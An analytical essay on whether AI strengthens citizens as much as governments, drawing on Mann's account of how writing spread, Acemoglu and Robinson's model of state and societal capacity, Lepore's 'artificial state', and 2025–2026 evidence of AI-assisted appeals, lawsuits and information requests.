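Anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot to explain a tax rule or draft an appeal against a tax demand. If citizens gain as much from AI as governments do, a state could reach much further into society and still remain under society's control. Mann's 1984 essay gives some reason to expect this, because he found that states had never managed to keep their administrative inventions to themselves.

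### How writing left the temples

Mann's main example is literacy. In Mesopotamia, writing began inside the state. Scribes at city temple storehouses used picture signs to record who possessed what and who owed what to the community. They later simplified the signs into cuneiform syllables, but their use stayed within the bureaucracy. Writing helped the Akkadian and later empires of the third and second millennia BC to run courts and send orders, and so supported despotic rule.

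Around 1000 BC two simpler tools, the alphabet and parchment, became common. Their leading users were peasant traders, village priests, and trading peoples such as the Arameans, Phoenicians and Greeks, who lived in loose federations of small states. Mann writes that from then on such groups rivalled the empires in power.

Writing spread partly because it became easier to learn. A cuneiform scribe had to learn hundreds of signs, while an alphabet has a few dozen letters at most. States also lost control of their inventions when their agents turned the despot's resources into private property. Sometimes society then collapsed. In other cases people kept using what the despotic state had created but no longer needed so strong a state, as happened in Christian Europe with its Roman inheritance.

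Techniques also moved from society to the state. In the Soviet Union, capitalist methods of accounting and surveillance came to support despotism. Mann left open whether such a state could stop the cycle, since its agents would have nowhere to take what they had acquired.

Seven years after he asked, the Soviet Union broke up, and many of its officials and managers took over the property they had been running, much as the agents of ancient states did in Mann's account. But the state kept more of its ability to watch people than of its factories, because the security services that succeeded the KGB retained many of its skills and files.

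### Does AI spread like writing?

Companies developed the current AI models and sold them to governments and the public at about the same time, so the public did not have to wait for the technology to spread from the state. The models are also very easy to use. Scholars of public administration divide the burden of dealing with a government office into learning the rules, complying with them, and coping with the stress. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) explains how AI can reduce all three by summarising regulations, filling in forms, and sparing people the stress of answering repeated letters. The paper cites an estimate that about 1 per cent of requests to Google's Gemini are for help in dealing with government.

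Cost and hardware limit how far citizens can catch up with the state. The most capable AI agents cost money, so people who can pay may gain the most. Open-weight models are free to copy, but the best of them need hardware that few households own.

The other limit is access to the state's data. A chatbot can explain the disability rules to a woman, but it doesn't have the office's data on how the last thousand people with her condition were treated. Mann's agents could take their literacy with them when they left, whereas an official who leaves a tax office cannot legally take its records. AI therefore spreads expert skill much more widely than it spreads the state's data.

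### Appeals, lawsuits and information requests

Schmitz and his co-authors searched 12 countries for public services that AI-assisted requests had put under strain, and found 84 cases in 11 of them. They included a case only if officials or a reputable outside source had blamed AI for the change. In 87 per cent of the cases, people used AI to write text and submitted it by hand. In half of the cases, the public body got both more requests and longer ones. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attribute much of a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025 to AI, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

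This shows that citizens in many places are using AI in their dealings with the state, but not how much difference it makes. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and officials with a backlog may find it convenient to blame AI.

Better data come from American federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases in which someone represented themselves was roughly 11 per cent for about two decades, and 16.8 per cent in the 2025 financial year. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs representing themselves. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of the facts. The share hardly changed in patent and securities cases, which need long expert work. A program that detects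 AI-written text flagged one in 800 sampled complaints from before ChatGPT, 1 per cent from 2023 and 18 per cent from early 2026.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that the data cannot prove that AI caused the rise. Shah and Levy accept this, since everybody got chatbots at once, which left no comparison group.

Many of these plaintiffs were also suing employers or lenders, not the state. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) finds that the self-represented share of civil rights cases, which include many suits against police forces and other public bodies, rose from 28 to 36 per cent. But the share fell by 2.3 percentage points in Social Security cases and 3.7 points in immigration cases, which nearly always challenge a federal decision. More of these plaintiffs may have found lawyers. Chatbots may also help less in these cases, because a plaintiff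 usually has to find a legal error in an existing record, which is harder than telling her story.

Help with drafting does not seem to win cases either. Cohen-Sasson used three features of style to identify complaints that plaintiffs had probably written with AI. These complaints cited more law than the rest, at 6.0 citations per thousand words against 4.4, but courts dismissed 61 per cent of them and 54 per cent of the rest. Plaintiffs may be using AI to file weak cases that lawyers would have turned down. Still, if 50 per cent more self-represented plaintiffs go to court and they keep winning at the same low rate, 50 per cent more will win.

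Even unsuccessful appeals can put pressure on a government, because it has to pay to answer them. Suppose an agency sends out 100,000 automated debt notices that bring in $300 each, or $30 million in total. Each appeal costs the agency $400 to answer. If 2 per cent of people appeal, the appeals cost $800,000. If AI makes appealing so easy that 40 per cent do, they cost $16 million, more than half of what the scheme earns. The people appealing would not have to know one another. But if the agency could use AI to answer appeals for $4 each, the cost would fall to $160,000 and the agency could continue the scheme.

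Requests for official information also matter because they let citizens get data that only the state holds. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) told public bodies in May 2026 how to handle requests that people write with AI. Such a request is as valid as any other, according to the law firm Clarke Willmott. But the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* reports that officials told the regulator these requests can be long, repetitive and unclear about what the person wants to know. Some also misquote the law. Markson (2026), in *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*, reports record numbers of requests to central government. mySociety's *New ICO guidance* (2026) welcomes easier contact with authorities but accepts that it has added to their burden. This added burden may mean that a journalist with one precise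 question waits longer for an answer.

### Watching officials and organising protests

Citizens can use AI to monitor officials when they have access to records of what officials do. In 2016 Brazilian volunteers launched Operação Serenata de Amor, whose software checked the expense claims of members of the lower house of Congress and posted suspicious ones on Twitter. This was possible only because the house publishes the claims.

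Dominick Skinner, an activist living in the Netherlands, worked with volunteers to identify masked U.S. immigration officers. They used AI to reconstruct the officers' faces from video and searched for matches online. Skinner said in 2025 that they had identified at least 20. The method is risky because the covered half of a reconstructed face is a guess, which can lead people to the wrong person. Facial recognition is usually used by the state to identify members of the public. The volunteers did the reverse, but on a tiny scale because they had no official database of faces.

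The government can also cut off such efforts by pressuring the companies they rely on. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, after the attorney general demanded it. ICEBlock did not depend on AI, but an AI tool for the same purpose would also need an app store or a web host.

The clearest example from a protest is in Kenya, where developers made chatbots in June 2024 that answered questions about an unpopular tax bill and about corruption allegations against politicians. People who would never have read the bill could ask what it would do to the price of bread. President William Ruto withdrew the bill after crowds broke into parliament and police shot protesters dead. The chatbots may have helped people understand the bill, but Ruto was responding to the crowds.

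### How governments respond

Public bodies responded in 56 per cent of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly with small measures. In 17 per cent they made it harder to submit anything. Australia considered bringing back fees for information requests, and Japanese officials blocked some comments on energy policy by internet address. In 25 per cent they introduced their own AI tools.

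In English planning, both the state and society use AI. A council drawing up its local plan may get thousands of comments, which take weeks to read and sort. The government has tested a tool called PlanAI to do part of this work (MHCLG Digital, *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans*, 2026). The councils that tried it found it useful for large numbers of comments but no replacement for planning officers (MHCLG Digital, *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis*, 2026). Meanwhile, developers use AI to draft their planning statements and residents use it to write objections (Duck, *What impact is AI having on planning systems?*, 2026).

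Residents may lose a way to show the council how much they care about an issue, even if the software summarises every comment accurately. A letter that took a minute to write is much weaker evidence of concern than one that took an evening, so officials have more reason to discount it. German and Japanese officials have already dismissed consultation responses in batches.

Schmitz and his co-authors expect governments to stop most floods, but fear they will use fees and other obstacles because these are quick to introduce. Fees and compulsory office visits deter poor people more than well-funded campaigners. Governments could also cut what they offer. Britain's benefits ministry, for instance, bases its budgets on the share of entitled people who have claimed in the past. If chatbots helped all of them to claim, ministers would have to find more money or restrict who qualifies.

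The researchers prefer digital identity checks, which would let a service limit each person to a fair number of requests and fill in information it already holds. This would work well for benefits. But verifying the identity of everyone who submits a complaint or public comment would also give the government a list of its critics, a drawback the researchers don't discuss. Registering citizens is one way states keep authoritarian regimes in power.

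### Can state and society grow strong together?

*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) gives a reason to think that a stronger state need not mean a weaker society. In its model, the elite builds state capacity, an idea taken largely from Mann's infrastructural power, and society builds its own capacity, meaning people's ability to organise and act together. Both kinds of capacity are useful in themselves, since a capable state can build roads and an organised village can look after its wells. Each side can also use its capacity against the other, and the winner sets policy.

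Call the state's capacity *s* and society's *x*. The larger *s* − *x* is, the more likely the elite is to win, though luck also plays a part. Extra effort changes the result most when the two sides are nearly equal, so that is when both have the strongest reason to keep building. When one side is far ahead, the other gives up and the leader can relax. Building capacity is also more expensive at the start, which makes it hard for a side that has fallen behind to recover. The model therefore ends in one of three ways:

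- If the elite starts well ahead, the result is a despotic state, as in Prussia.
- If society starts well ahead, the state stays weak, as in Montenegro, where clans prevented one from forming until the twentieth century.
- If they start about level, both grow, as in Switzerland. Acemoglu and Robinson call this an inclusive state and predict that it will end up with the most state capacity.

A growing state can strengthen society, as happened in Britain. The sociologist Charles Tilly found that most British protests in the mid-eighteenth century concerned local people and issues. As the government raised more money and employed more staff, people had more reason to take their demands to Parliament, and by the 1830s they were doing so through national associations. This resembles the two-way influence between state and society in Mann's later work, but Acemoglu and Robinson add that a growing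 state does not always strengthen society.

AI could have opposite effects in two countries. Suppose that people stop organising once the state's lead over society exceeds 3 units, and that AI adds 2 units to that lead. If the state led by 1 before AI, its lead becomes 3 and people have reason to organise harder, but if it led by 2, its lead becomes 4 and they stop. By this reasoning, a country could lose the balance between state and society because its unions, parties and associations were already in decline when AI arrived, even if its government used AI no more aggressively than neighbouring governments did.

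AI could also upset the balance by helping citizens only as individuals. A chatbot that drafts one claimant's appeal adds nothing to *x*, which measures what people can do together. Ostrom, whose work Acemoglu and Robinson draw on, found that a group has trouble acting together unless its members can communicate, come to trust one another and expect to share a future. AI could help with some of this, for example by translating between neighbours who speak different languages, but most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is of people using it to write to an office on their own.

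China fits part of the model. Its local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after protests, as the model would lead us to expect of an elite that society challenges. Police calls to protesters after 2022 made it harder for people to organise again. But Acemoglu and Robinson class China as despotic, so they expect it to build less capacity than inclusive states. China does rank below western Europe on tax revenue, a common measure of capacity, but not on its ability to find and watch people. Their prediction may therefore hold for some kinds of capacity and fail for surveillance.

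### Lepore's artificial state

The Harvard historian Jill Lepore thinks automation is damaging society's ability to govern itself. Her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026) defines the artificial state as "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations". According to *Rule by automation*, Szalai's (2026) review of the book, Lepore traces this state to a sensible wish for efficient government. Officials first counted people in a census, then gave them identification numbers, and later relied on predictions about them. A republic is supposed to settle its affairs by argument over facts that citizens can check. Lepore argues that when it relies on predictions nobody can check, it becomes more like a monarchy that claims to know the will of God.

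Lepore is especially concerned about elections. Campaigns have used computers to analyse voters since the late 1950s, and she accepts that this can be reasonable. But politicians who can get answers from data have less need to talk to the people they represent. In Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’*, she describes 2026 as the year of the first AI election, when voters asked chatbots how to vote while campaigns used AI to analyse the voters and write messages to them. Both sides might be better informed than before without ever having met. She also blames citizens who post about politics but do not go to the polling station, where they would have to talk to their neighbours.

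Szalai finds this picture of participation close to sentimental, because someone in a badly paid job who rushes to vote before the polls close is probably not thinking about democratic fellowship. Evidence on digital services partly supports her. Schmitz and his co-authors cite studies which found that online registration consistently raises the number of people on the electoral roll, and that an app for reporting problems in Boston raised reports by a third. If politics depended on turning up in person, many of the people who now take part would be left out.

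Lepore's argument is stronger as a point about organising than about voting. A person can vote well without knowing any other voters, but she needs to know other tenants to start a tenants' association. If the government uses data to learn what tenants want, she also has one less reason to start one.

Lepore does not think the outcome is fixed, and she sees a growing backlash against technology companies, including proposals such as New York's moratorium on data centres. People campaigning for such a measure have to find one another, agree on a demand and take it to legislators, which builds the kind of capacity Acemoglu and Robinson describe.
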